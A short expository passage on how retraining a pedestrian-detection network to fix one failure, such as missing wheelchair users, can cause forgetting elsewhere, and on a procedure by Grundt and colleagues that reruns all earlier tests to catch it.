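Retraining to correct one breach can cause another. If engineers add many images of wheelchair users, the detector may find them more reliably but become worse at finding people behind parked cars. Grundt and colleagues assume that a network's internal representation can shift significantly when new data differ from the old, and that the network may then lose what it had learned. Their procedure includes a test for this loss, which for a detector would mean rerunning every earlier rule and detection test, including those unrelated to the repair.
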